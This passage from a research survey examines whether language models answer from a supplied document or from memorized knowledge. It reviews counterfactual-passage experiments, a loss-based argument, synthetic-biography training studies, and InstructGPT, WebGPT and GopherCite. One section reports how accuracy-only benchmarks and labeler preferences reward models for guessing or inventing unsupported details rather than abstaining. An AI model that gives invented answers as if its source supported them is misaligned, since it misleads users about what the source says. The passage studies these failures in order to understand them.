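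Span selectors almost never gave the remembered answer, as expected of systems that can only copy from the passage. But they still failed to choose the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA, even though they had answered the same questions correctly before the swap. In a sample of 40 such answers, 26 were unrelated parts of the passage.

A fall in the reader's confidence is only a weak sign that it has ignored its passage, which limits how well a system could catch these errors by abstaining when confidence falls. Longpre and colleagues compared the probability that the reader gave its answer before and after each swap. On development questions with familiar answers, confidence fell in 62% of the cases where the reader repeated the original answer, compared with 86% of those where it gave a different one and the 50% expected by chance.

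### Training on swapped passages

Longpre and colleagues also tried to reduce memorization by adding swapped passages to the training set, with the substitute marked as the correct answer. The remembered answer is wrong in these examples, so the reader model has to use the passage. They could make a swap only where the retrieved passage contained the answer, and the new examples came to about 25% of the original training set. The table shows the memorization ratio on swapped passages and the exact-match score on unaltered ones, in percent, before and after the change.

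| Questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Development set, answer also in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| Development set, answer not in training | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The ratio fell sharply, but the same program made the swaps for training and testing, so the reader had already been trained on this kind of passage. The gains in exact match are better evidence that it had learned to rely on the passage, since they come from unaltered passages. These gains were largest on NewsQA and on questions with unfamiliar answers, where memory could help least. The score on the training questions fell, probably because the reader had been getting some of them right from memory. Researchers later trained much larger models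 on counterfactual passages, also to make them rely more on the source text.

### Readers with many good passages

Chen and colleagues objected that a reader in a working system rarely has just one passage. They repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. It processes each passage separately alongside the question, then draws on all of them as it writes the answer. They trained readers with between 1 and 100 passages per question and made the swap in every passage that mentioned the answer. These are their results in percent, for readers that had the same number of passages in training and in the test:

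| Passages | Questions with the answer in a passage | Original answers | Substitutes | Ratio | Ratio on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 50.4 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

All columns except the last are for Natural Questions. Readers almost never gave the remembered answer on that dataset when they had 20 or more passages. They did so more often on TriviaQA, but the ratio still fell by three quarters between 1 passage and 100.

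This result mostly supports the explanation given by Longpre and colleagues, although it looks like a contradiction. When Chen and colleagues tested the reader trained with 100 passages on only one, its ratio was 1.5%, against 14.1% for the reader trained with one. Both had a single passage in the test, so the difference must have come from training. The single training passage lacked the answer about half the time, whereas at least one of the 100 passages nearly always contained it, so the reader trained with 100 could learn to look for the answer in the passages.

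How a system reads its passages may matter as well as how many it reads. Chen and colleagues also tested the system of Lewis and colleagues, which does not read its passages together. With five passages, its ratio was 15.3%, compared with 4.8% for Fusion-in-Decoder. But its retriever was also worse, finding the answer for only 62.5% of questions, so the design may account for only part of the gap.

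Memory had more influence when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues took the reader trained with 100 passages and replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. If the reader had relied only on the passages, it should have given the original and substitute answers about equally often. It gave the original 52% of the time and the substitute 25% on Natural Questions, and 59% and 15% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader used its memory to break ties.

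Answers learned in fine-tuning probably explain part of the preference, but the reader also favored the original when the answer had never appeared in its fine-tuning data. On Natural Questions, the original made up 62% of the matching answers in such cases, against 71% when the answer had appeared. The rest of the preference may come from T5's earlier training, or from swapped passages that read oddly next to the unaltered ones. *Rich Knowledge Sources* gives the example of a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, where the program replaced the answer with "Heartbreak Hotel".

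Partial swaps are still hard for recent models. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the entities in documents used for reasoning tasks with fictitious ones and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. When all the names are fictitious, a model has no familiar names to associate with conflicting facts.

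Chen and colleagues also found that a reader with a low memorization ratio can still misread the passage. In this test they left the answer in place and changed the verb around it. For the question of when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, the passage now said that the 1995 Bills "did not win" it, so a reader should no longer answer "1995". But when every sentence containing the answer was negated, readers still gave the original answer in more than 70% of cases. Changing the verb to "might win" had even less effect. The readers had learned to copy a suitable name or date from the passage whether or not the passage supported it, much like the span selectors that failed on SQuAD 2.0 in 2018.

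Neither set of experiments is a good guide to how a modern chat model treats a contract or a news report. The largest model tested had 11 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. Chen and colleagues expected their reassuring result to fail for models that had memorized much more. The answers were only a few words long, which made them easy to score but gave a model less chance than a full paragraph would to mix remembered details with the passage. The swaps also changed only a name, so a passage could put Taiwan into the First World War while the rest of the text still described Germany. Later studies used coherent false passages, and models often treated those differently.

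The wording of the question may matter as much as any of this. Fouilhé and colleagues gave the same model the same false statement about a capital city and varied only how they asked for the capital. In the most extreme case, the change in wording moved the share of answers given from memory by 95 percentage points. Longpre and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had less reason to worry about wording because they fine-tuned their readers on a fixed format. But fine-tuning also led the readers to memorize answers and, when the training passages were poor, to ignore passages. A base model has had no such training and might respond quite differently to a passage about Taiwan's part in the war.

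## Why learning to predict text does not teach a model to defer to a document

Training a base model only to predict text does not reward it for treating a document as the authority on a question, or for declining to answer when the document doesn't contain the answer. It does reward the model for using what it has just read as well as what it remembers, and in some conditions it produces a model that follows documents almost without exception. The usual explanation for unfaithful answers, that a base model sticks to what it remembers, is therefore incomplete.

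### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a text made of tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, the loss is

L = −Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>).

Each term depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the term is 0 nats for a probability of 100%, 0.69 nats for 50% and 4.6 nats for 1%, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A document in the input is just some of the earlier tokens, and the formula doesn't mark it as a source. A good prediction lowers the loss by the same amount whether it came from the document or from the weights.

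Suppose that 99% of shops' returns policies allow 30 days, that the other 1% divide evenly among 100 other periods, and that every policy states its period twice. At the second mention, a model could copy the first. A model that used only its memory would instead give "30" a probability of 99% and each alternative 0.01%. Its average loss on that token would be

0.99 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.01 × (−ln 0.0001) ≈ 0.010 + 0.092 ≈ 0.10 nats.

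A model that copied the period would have almost no loss on it, so training does favor copying. But the advantage is only 0.0002 nats per token if each policy is 500 tokens long, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the one policy in a hundred that departs from the norm.

Copying reduces the loss much more when memory doesn't help. If each policy also names the shop's manager twice, and the manager could be any of 100 equally likely people, the second mention adds 4.6 nats to the loss of a model that doesn't copy, about 45 times as much as the returns period adds. Web text is full of names, prices and dates that appear in only one document. These are probably the main reason that base models copy well from their input, an ability suggested by GPT-3's score on CoQA in 2020.

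A model that can copy a manager's name could also copy an unusual returns period, but later text does not always repeat earlier text. After "Many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but it is actually", the next word is "Canberra", and a model that copied "Sydney" would be wrong. Pages also contain misprints, jokes and old figures that a later sentence corrects. When an earlier statement conflicts with the model's memory, the best prediction depends only on how often each one matched what came next in similar training text. Someone who supplies a returns policy wants the model to follow it even if every other shop on the web has a different one, but the training loss does not include that requirement.

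### When the document has no answer

In ordinary text, a question usually comes just before its answer. Shops publish customers' questions because they can answer them, and forum users who don't know an answer rarely post to say so. The answer also tends to add something new, since few writers ask a question they have just answered. So if the text so far doesn't mention return postage, that isn't evidence that the next line won't mention it.

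Suppose that on pages like the shoe shop's, 70% of the replies to questions about return postage are that the customer pays, 25% are that the shop pays, and 5% are invitations to contact the shop. A base model that had learned these proportions exactly and sampled its replies from them would predict this web text perfectly. But given the shop's policy, which doesn't cover postage, it would make an unsupported claim 95% of the time. The ability to copy wouldn't help, because the policy contains no answer to copy.

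Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of a related failure, in which a base model makes up facts about the world. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, but it has seen many sentences with a date where the birthday would go.

Their central result compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a certain threshold. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share sorted wrongly, the share of errors in what the model writes satisfies

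err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. For birthdays the model has never seen, sorting valid statements from false ones is close to random guessing, so err<sub>iiv</sub> can approach 50%. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and δ tends to be small because reducing the loss also reduces δ. The error rate on such birthdays can therefore approach 100%.

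A further result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a model that abstained as often as people do would still answer some questions whose answers it had never seen.

This argument applies only partly to documents. If the supplied text states a birthday, the model does not need to have learned it, so the result gives no reason to expect a mistake. If the document does not contain the answer, one could count every unsupported claim as an error, but the proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Ordinary text contains many errors by that definition, because answers on web pages often add information that is not in the preceding text, and a model that imitated such text perfectly would therefore be unfaithful.

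### Tests that reward a guess

The further training that developers give base models could in principle teach them to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *q* of being right, guessing scores *q* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing scores higher whenever *q* is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

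OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Test scores influence which data and methods developers choose, so developers may unintentionally train models to favor guessing.

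Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores errors. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a safeguard on four commercial models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 with a one-point penalty for each error. The other three models changed in the same directions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four.

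The models answered these questions from memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive also applies to systems with a search step, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. For a question about a supplied document, whether guessing improves the score depends on the grader. On SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, guessing gained nothing. But a grader who knows that the shoe shop's customers do pay for postage, and checks only whether the answer says so, will reward a model for inventing the policy. On the figures above, that guess would be right 70% of the time, whereas a random birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Grading for correctness alone therefore rewards unfaithful answers most where a model's general knowledge is good. None of these studies measured how much such grading has changed the way models treat documents.

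### Training answers that their source does not support

Developers also train models on documents paired with written responses, and the same loss applies to the response. If the response contains a claim that the document doesn't support, training teaches the model to add such claims. Suppose a training example pairs the shoe shop's policy with the reply, "You have 21 days. Keep the original box," and the policy doesn't mention the box. A model that kept to the policy might give the second sentence a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9 nats. That is nearly 70 times the loss from ignoring the returns period in the earlier example, so even a small number of such responses could outweigh many examples that favor copying. Passages that lacked the answer had a similar effect on the readers that Longpre and colleagues trained in 2021.

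Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had people check the standard datasets used to train dialogue systems to answer from a supplied text. More than 60% of the responses in the datasets were hallucinated, meaning the text did not support them. Models trained on these datasets hallucinated even more often. This suggests that bad examples were not the only cause, since a model that merely imitated its training responses would have hallucinated at about the same rate.

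The evidence on news summaries is less direct. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries that systems produced, but this figure doesn't show how much of the problem came from the summaries used in training. *FEQA* (2020) compares systems trained on two collections of news articles. The summaries in one, CNN/DM, mostly copy from the article, while those in the other, XSum, reword it heavily. Systems trained on CNN/DM were considerably more faithful, and two of those trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. The errors also differed, with conflicts with the article more common after training on CNN/DM and added material more common after training on XSum. But rewording is harder than copying, and people agreed less about what counted as faithful in the XSum summaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the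 effect of unsupported training examples.

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes XSum's reference summaries as "likely hallucinated" and tests a program that corrects a model's summaries by replacing suspect names. The program changed 13.3% of the summaries. On those, an automatic measure of faithfulness to the article rose from 22.5% to 25.6%, while word overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-L) fell from 38.6 to 36.6. Both changes are small, but training a model to match those references would push its summaries away from the article.

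### Models trained on invented biographies

None of this shows what plain text prediction does when a document contradicts something the model has learned well. Web text is too varied for researchers to tell which of its properties matter, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated their own text for *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They used a program to create fictional people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a subject of study, and to turn these details into short biographies with sentences such as "Annika Klara Wickizer was given life on November 10, 2079."

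Kim and colleagues trained small, eight-layer language models from scratch for 16,000 steps on biographies of 50,000 of these people. Each fact had seven wordings. Five appeared in training, one in the documents supplied during testing, and one as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. Because the wording always differed, a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen.

Every 100 steps, they ran three tests on a random sample of 200 people. In the recall test, the model completed a sentence about someone from the training data, with no document. In the reading test, it received biographies of three people who were not in the training data and completed a sentence about one of them. In the conflict test, the sentence was about someone from the training data, but the supplied biography had different values for all the facts, so the model's answer showed whether it had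 used the document or its memory.

The results depended heavily on how the biographies appeared in training:

| Training text | Reading about new people | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One biography per person | Never learned | Used memory |
| Two matching biographies per person in each document | Learned early | Used the document |
| The same, with 1% of facts altered in the first biography | Learned, then fell to 31.5% | Shifted from document to memory |
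| The same alterations, with some people appearing much more often | 84.0% at the end of training | Used memory for common people and the document for rare ones |

The model learned to look up facts in a document only when the document repeated them. When each person had only one biography in a document, the model had no earlier mention of a fact to look back at. With two biographies, it had to recall the fact at the first mention but could copy it at the second. Kim and colleagues shuffled the biographies of three people together in each document to stop the model from copying the last birthplace it had seen.

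The model trained on clean, repeated biographies is the clearest evidence against the usual explanation. Without a document, it gave the correct value an average probability of 99.8%, yet it consistently followed an altered biography that contradicted what it had learned. It had no training on instructions or question answering. In its training text, the second mention of a value had always matched the first, so copying the first had never been a mistake.

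The altered facts reversed this. Kim and colleagues changed values only in the first biography, with a probability of 1%, and left the second one correct. For a person the model knew well, memory was now always right in the second biography, while copying from the first was wrong 1% of the time. As in the returns-policy example, but with copying and memory swapped, a model that only copied and spread its last 1% over 100 alternatives would have an average loss of about 0.10 nats, while a model that used memory would have almost none. That small difference was enough to change the model's behavior. It followed the document early in training, then gradually moved to memory as its recall improved.

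The model also largely lost the ability to read about new people, even though memory could not help it with them. The training text contained only people whom the model eventually knew, so nothing rewarded it for keeping the ability. Its attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects a prediction, moved away from the answer in the document and towards the person's name. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable loss in models that learn a task from examples in the input. After long training, a strategy that relies partly on the weights can replace that ability, although the paper also reports a set-up in which the ability lasted.

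Making some people much more common than others prevented most of the damage. Kim and colleagues used a Zipfian distribution, in which the person at rank *r* appears with probability proportional to 1/*r*. The tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the first. The model never learned the rarest people well, so it still needed the document. The following figures compare reading accuracy at the end of training.

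| Share of facts altered | Everyone equally common | Zipfian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the document conflicted with its memory, the model now used memory for the most common 5% of people and the document for the rarest 5%. It sometimes followed the document about a rare person even when it could recall the correct fact. When people appeared with uneven frequency but no facts were altered, the model followed the document almost regardless of its confidence in what it remembered. All three properties were therefore necessary for the model to use both sources and choose between them according to its confidence.

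The balance was fairly delicate. Reading faded as before when the distribution was much flatter, and recall never developed when it was much steeper. Recall also didn't develop within the same number of steps when there were 100,000 people instead of 50,000. These are tiny models trained on four kinds of fact, so a figure such as 1% probably doesn't transfer to web text. Still, Kim and colleagues warn that developers who remove repetition from their training data, or equalize how often facts appear, could unintentionally damage a model's use of documents.

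### The same pattern in real models

To see whether ordinary web text has similar effects, Kim and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of base models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They tested recall with real capital cities and reading with invented countries, such as Rinquo, whose capital is Shina. In the conflict test, the input gave a false capital for a real country, such as Beijing for Argentina.

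As with the biographies, Pythia learned to use a supplied statement before it learned to recall facts, so it followed the statement at first and later shifted to memory. It remained good at answering from statements about invented countries. By the end of training, the largest version tested, with 6.9 billion weights, gave the real capital in 86.8% of conflicts and the supplied one in 5.3%. The preference for memory was weaker in smaller versions. OLMo-7B, a base model from another developer, gave the real capital 55.1% of the time and the supplied one 38.9%.

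This fits the experiment, but the explanation is unconfirmed because nobody retrained Pythia on text without errors or repetition. Capitals are also among the most repeated facts on the web, and "Beijing" is an absurd answer for Argentina. The results could be quite different for a moderately well-known fact and a plausible alternative.

The preference was also easy to change. After Kim and colleagues tuned both models on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and responses, Pythia gave the supplied capital 77.7% of the time and OLMo 71.6%. They also trained their biography models for another 500 steps on biographies of only 1,000 people. Training on clean biographies made a model that had favored memory rely on it less, while training on biographies with altered facts made a model that had followed documents rely more on memory.

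### Training on longer documents

A related question is what happens as developers train on longer stretches of text, which give a model more to look back at. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, propose that useful information in the input reduces a model's need to store it. Let *I<sub>k</sub>*(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the expected error at or below ρ, when the model can see *k* tokens. They prove that

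*I<sub>m</sub>*(ρ) ≤ *I<sub>k</sub>*(ρ) whenever *m* > *k*.

A model that sees more tokens can always ignore the extra ones, so it never needs to store more than a model that sees fewer. This proves only that a model could store less with a longer input, so the paper also reports experiments on whether models actually do.

In the first, they trained base models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only how many tokens a model could see at once. Scores on multiple-choice questions with no document improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell. This is only indirect evidence about documents, because nobody tested whether the models that saw more text followed documents more closely. The models were also small, and old books are a poor source for the science and common-sense questions in the test.

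In the second, more relevant experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with up to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse with no documents, and worse still when the documents supported a wrong answer. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction". In a closed-domain task, however, a model is faithful when it gives the wrong answer its document supports, so this result shows that relevant training documents make a model keep to its source.

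They also found that the shift depends on which solution is easier to learn. Small models trained on artificial tasks relied more on worked examples in the input when given more of them for simple operations on bits and strings. The number of examples made no difference for single-digit arithmetic.

Training on long inputs may teach a model to look things up, but a long document can still make a particular fact harder to find when the model answers a question. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a supplied text contradicts a model's memory, the model becomes more likely to answer from memory as the text gets longer.

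### How much of the usual explanation survives

Learning to predict text teaches a model to favor whichever source, its memory or the document, was more reliable in the training text. For most details in most documents, that is the document. The claim that base models rely on memory over the document holds best for very well-known facts, such as capital cities, where an unusual statement on a web page is more likely to be a mistake than new information.

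A model given a small shop's returns policy has probably never read about the shop before, and what it knows about shops in general is a much weaker guide than what it knows about Argentina. A base model should therefore mostly follow the document, as it does for the rare people in the biographies. If so, it will usually answer "21 days" when asked how long customers have to return shoes, and it is more likely to get the question about postage wrong.

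The explanation still holds for documents that do not contain the answer. Kim and colleagues never tested a question that neither the document nor the model's memory could answer, but the model would probably have given a value anyway, because every sentence in its training biographies gave one and none reported that a birth date was unknown. For a person it had never seen, with no document, the model assigned the right value an average probability of 2.4%. Span selectors needed unanswerable training questions to learn to abstain, and a generating model needs similar examples or rewards.

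## The first training that rewarded staying with the source, 2022 and 2023

Between late 2021 and early 2023, several groups trained language models, at least partly, to answer from a supplied text. Some used people's preferences between answers, and others used quotations or altered passages. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so the results are better evidence of what each kind of training does than of how current models behave.

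### InstructGPT and people's preferences

OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in three steps: demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. The rankings matter most here, because they determined what the last step rewarded. A labeler ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a score *r*. For two responses *A* and *B*, the scores are meant to satisfy

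P(labeler prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*))).

Nothing in this formula refers to a source. A response with invented details gets a low score only if labelers tend to rank such responses low. Suppose the shoe shop's policy doesn't mention return postage, and a customer asks who pays it. If 70% of labelers find "The customer does" more helpful than "The policy doesn't say", the reward model learns to score the invented answer ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher.

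Reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference like this into a strong tendency. It trains the model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that learned from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.02. If the objective had only these two terms, the best possible model's odds of giving the higher-scoring reply would be exp(0.85/0.02) times the earlier model's odds, or more than a billion billion times. Real training stops far short of this, and InstructGPT's objective also included predicting web text, but the labelers' preferences still mattered a great deal.

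Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness when producing the training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions define truthfulness on tasks such as summarization as using only information from the input and "not making up details that are not part of the input description". Under these instructions, labelers could still favor a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high. Labelers also recorded whether each output contained a hallucination, but the reward model learned from the rankings, so training penalized invented content only to the extent that it lowered a response's rank.

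A minority of the training prompts involved a source text, though the share depends on how they are counted. Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts by type, and 45.6% asked for free generation, such as a short story. Summarization made up 4.2%, closed question answering (for example, about a supplied story) 2.6%, and extracting information from a text 1.9%, or 8.7% in all. A separate tag for closed-domain tasks covers 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts and 27.4% of those with demonstrations. This tag probably also includes requests such as rewriting a résumé, which start from a text too.

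On closed-domain prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's, with models of three sizes pooled. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with staying closer to the source. One sample prompt supplied a news article about unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend. Instead of answering, GPT-3 continued the article with paragraphs of new statistics and a quotation from an economist. Any training on requests and responses would make this kind of invention rarer, because it teaches the model to answer the request.

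InstructGPT gave two trends for this prompt. One was that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, but the article reports that gains had slowed. Even the human demonstration misstates an earlier week's jobless claims as 860,000, when the article gives 866,000.

Another prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The human demonstration listed the nine ingredients. InstructGPT's list called for eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, although the recipe gives no quantities for these. Both InstructGPT and GPT-3 also added an instruction to bake the dish at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes, which isn't in the recipe. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, so both probably drew on what GPT-3 had learned from similar recipes. A labeler who put helpfulness first might have ranked InstructGPT's list highly, because a shopper might find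 the quantities helpful.

Results on SQuAD 2.0, with its unanswerable questions, also give little sign of better reading. The prompt told the models to reply "Not in background" if the passage lacked the answer. These are the F1 scores of the largest models:

| | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| After demonstrations only | 57.7 | 65.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, without web text | 43.7 | 52.0 |
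| InstructGPT (reinforcement learning with web text mixed in) | 59.9 | 69.9 |

A correct answer gets a lower F1 score when it is written as a full sentence, so a change of style may explain part of the drop. Still, InstructGPT scored no higher than GPT-3 here, even though it made up much less on customers' prompts. Later studies found more direct evidence that instruction tuning can weaken grounding.

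### Answers that come with quotations

A paragraph-long answer is hard to judge without researching the subject. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reduced this work by making the model collect its own evidence. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations from the current page. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations.

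The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. A reward model then learned from about 16,000 comparisons between answers, nearly all to questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection. To answer a new question, the best version wrote 64 answers and returned the one with the highest reward score. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Answers from Krishna and colleagues' generator, which had barely used its retrieved paragraphs, won only 23% of their comparisons with Reddit answers.

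Neither percentage measures how well the sources supported the answers. The instructions emphasized trustworthy references, but training used only the overall judgment of whether one answer was better than, worse than or as good as the other. A lively answer with one unsupported sentence could therefore receive a higher reward than a dull answer that was fully supported. For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed the references to make the two kinds of answer look alike, which left people with no sources to check the answers against.

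Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked about support separately. Their system, GopherCite, was a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher model. It received a question with either long extracts from pages found by Google Search or a single document from the user, then wrote an answer, the title of a document and a quotation. In one example about the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo, it answered "A Great Dane dog" and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Great Dane. While the model wrote a quotation, the software could restrict it to exact text from the document. Span selectors had the same constraint, but in GopherCite it applied only to the quotation, and the answer could still contain anything.

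Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. The evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true" without further information. This standard is close to faithfulness, except that raters also had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. They could therefore mark down a faithful answer drawn from an inaccurate page.

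Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers to predict which answer raters would prefer. They also trained it to predict whether raters would call an answer both plausible and supported. They used its scores for reinforcement learning and to choose among many candidate answers. The figures below are the percentages of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

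| | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, after training on well-rated examples | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning as well | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Best set-up that chose among 16 or 64 answers | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| With the option to decline, attempting 70% of questions | over 90 | over 80 |

The margins of error are six to eight points because there were so few questions. The reference answers and evidence in Natural Questions scored 83.5%, so a score of 80% was about as good as human work on questions with short answers.

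Most of the improvement came from generating many answers and keeping one. This shows that raters' judgments of support can be learned, but not that the model itself had become that much more faithful. Using the same model's first answer would have brought the score back to 50% on Natural Questions, where the best set-up used no reinforcement learning, and to 46% on ELI5, where the best set-up did use it.

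The option to decline also came from outside the model. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite always to answer, and the software replaced its best answer with "I don't know" if that answer's reward score fell below a threshold. Without this option, the system gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones to 100 questions from Natural Questions. If it answers only 70 of them, and 90% of those answers are good, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. Declining the other 30 questions therefore withholds 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. The score also doesn't show why an answer is poor, so "I don't know" doesn't mean that the documents lack the answer.

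Two features of GopherCite limit what its support rates show about grounding. The model writes its answer before its quotation, which in terms of probability is

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents).

The model could recall an answer and then find a sentence that agrees with it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure that the model based its answer on the quotation. This may not matter to someone checking a fact, but it means that a model can have a high support rate while answering from memory, at least where its memory and the documents agree.

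The reward model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the document. Suppose a customer asks whether the shoe shop will take back shoes bought in the spring. The model could reply, "Yes, you'll get store credit," and quote "The shop refunds the price as store credit." The sentence before it in the document sets a 21-day limit, which makes the reply misleading, but the reward model would not receive that sentence.

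Training rewarded GopherCite for answers that agreed with a document, and its answers improved in that respect. But it did no better than its baselines on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues explain that a document can support a claim that isn't true, for example if it describes a fictional world.

### Training on altered passages

A quotation can only show that an answer agrees with the source. To teach a model to use a passage that contradicts its memory, researchers returned to the swapped passages that Longpre and colleagues had added to their training data in 2021. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, combined these with passages that don't contain the answer. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, they wanted to turn a model *M* into a model *M′* such that

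- *M′*(*c*, *q*) is the answer in *c*, if *c* contains one, and
- *M′*(*c*, *q*) = *M*(*q*) otherwise.

The passage should thus override memory if it answers the question and have no effect if it doesn't. One of their questions asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. To produce a false answer, they gave T5 several examples of a "game of writing fake answers", and it came up with Russia. The different kinds of passage then lead to these training targets:

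| Passage supplied with the question | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| The officials met in Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
| The same passage, with "Russia" in place of "Hungary" | Russia (from context) |
| A passage that doesn't contain the answer | Whatever the model answered from memory before this training, then "(irrelevant context)" |
| None | The same remembered answer, then "(empty context)" |

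In the bottom half of the table, the model is meant to answer rather than abstain. Asked about postage, a model with this training should reply something like "The customer (irrelevant context)". The answer is still unsupported, and in a closed-domain task it would be a failure. Li and colleagues intended the training for cases where a search engine returns the wrong page and the user still wants an answer. The label at least shows where the answer came from, and a shop could program its software to replace every reply marked "irrelevant context" with an abstention. How well that worked would depend on how well the model recognized irrelevant passages.

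They trained two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 billion to 540 billion weights. The main test used altered passages for questions that all five models could already answer from memory. These are probably the questions on which a model most often ignores the passage. The largest PaLM gave the altered answer 24 times as often after this training as after ordinary fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is always the reference answer, whatever the passage contains. The rate after the new training can't exceed 100%, so the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was at most about 4%.

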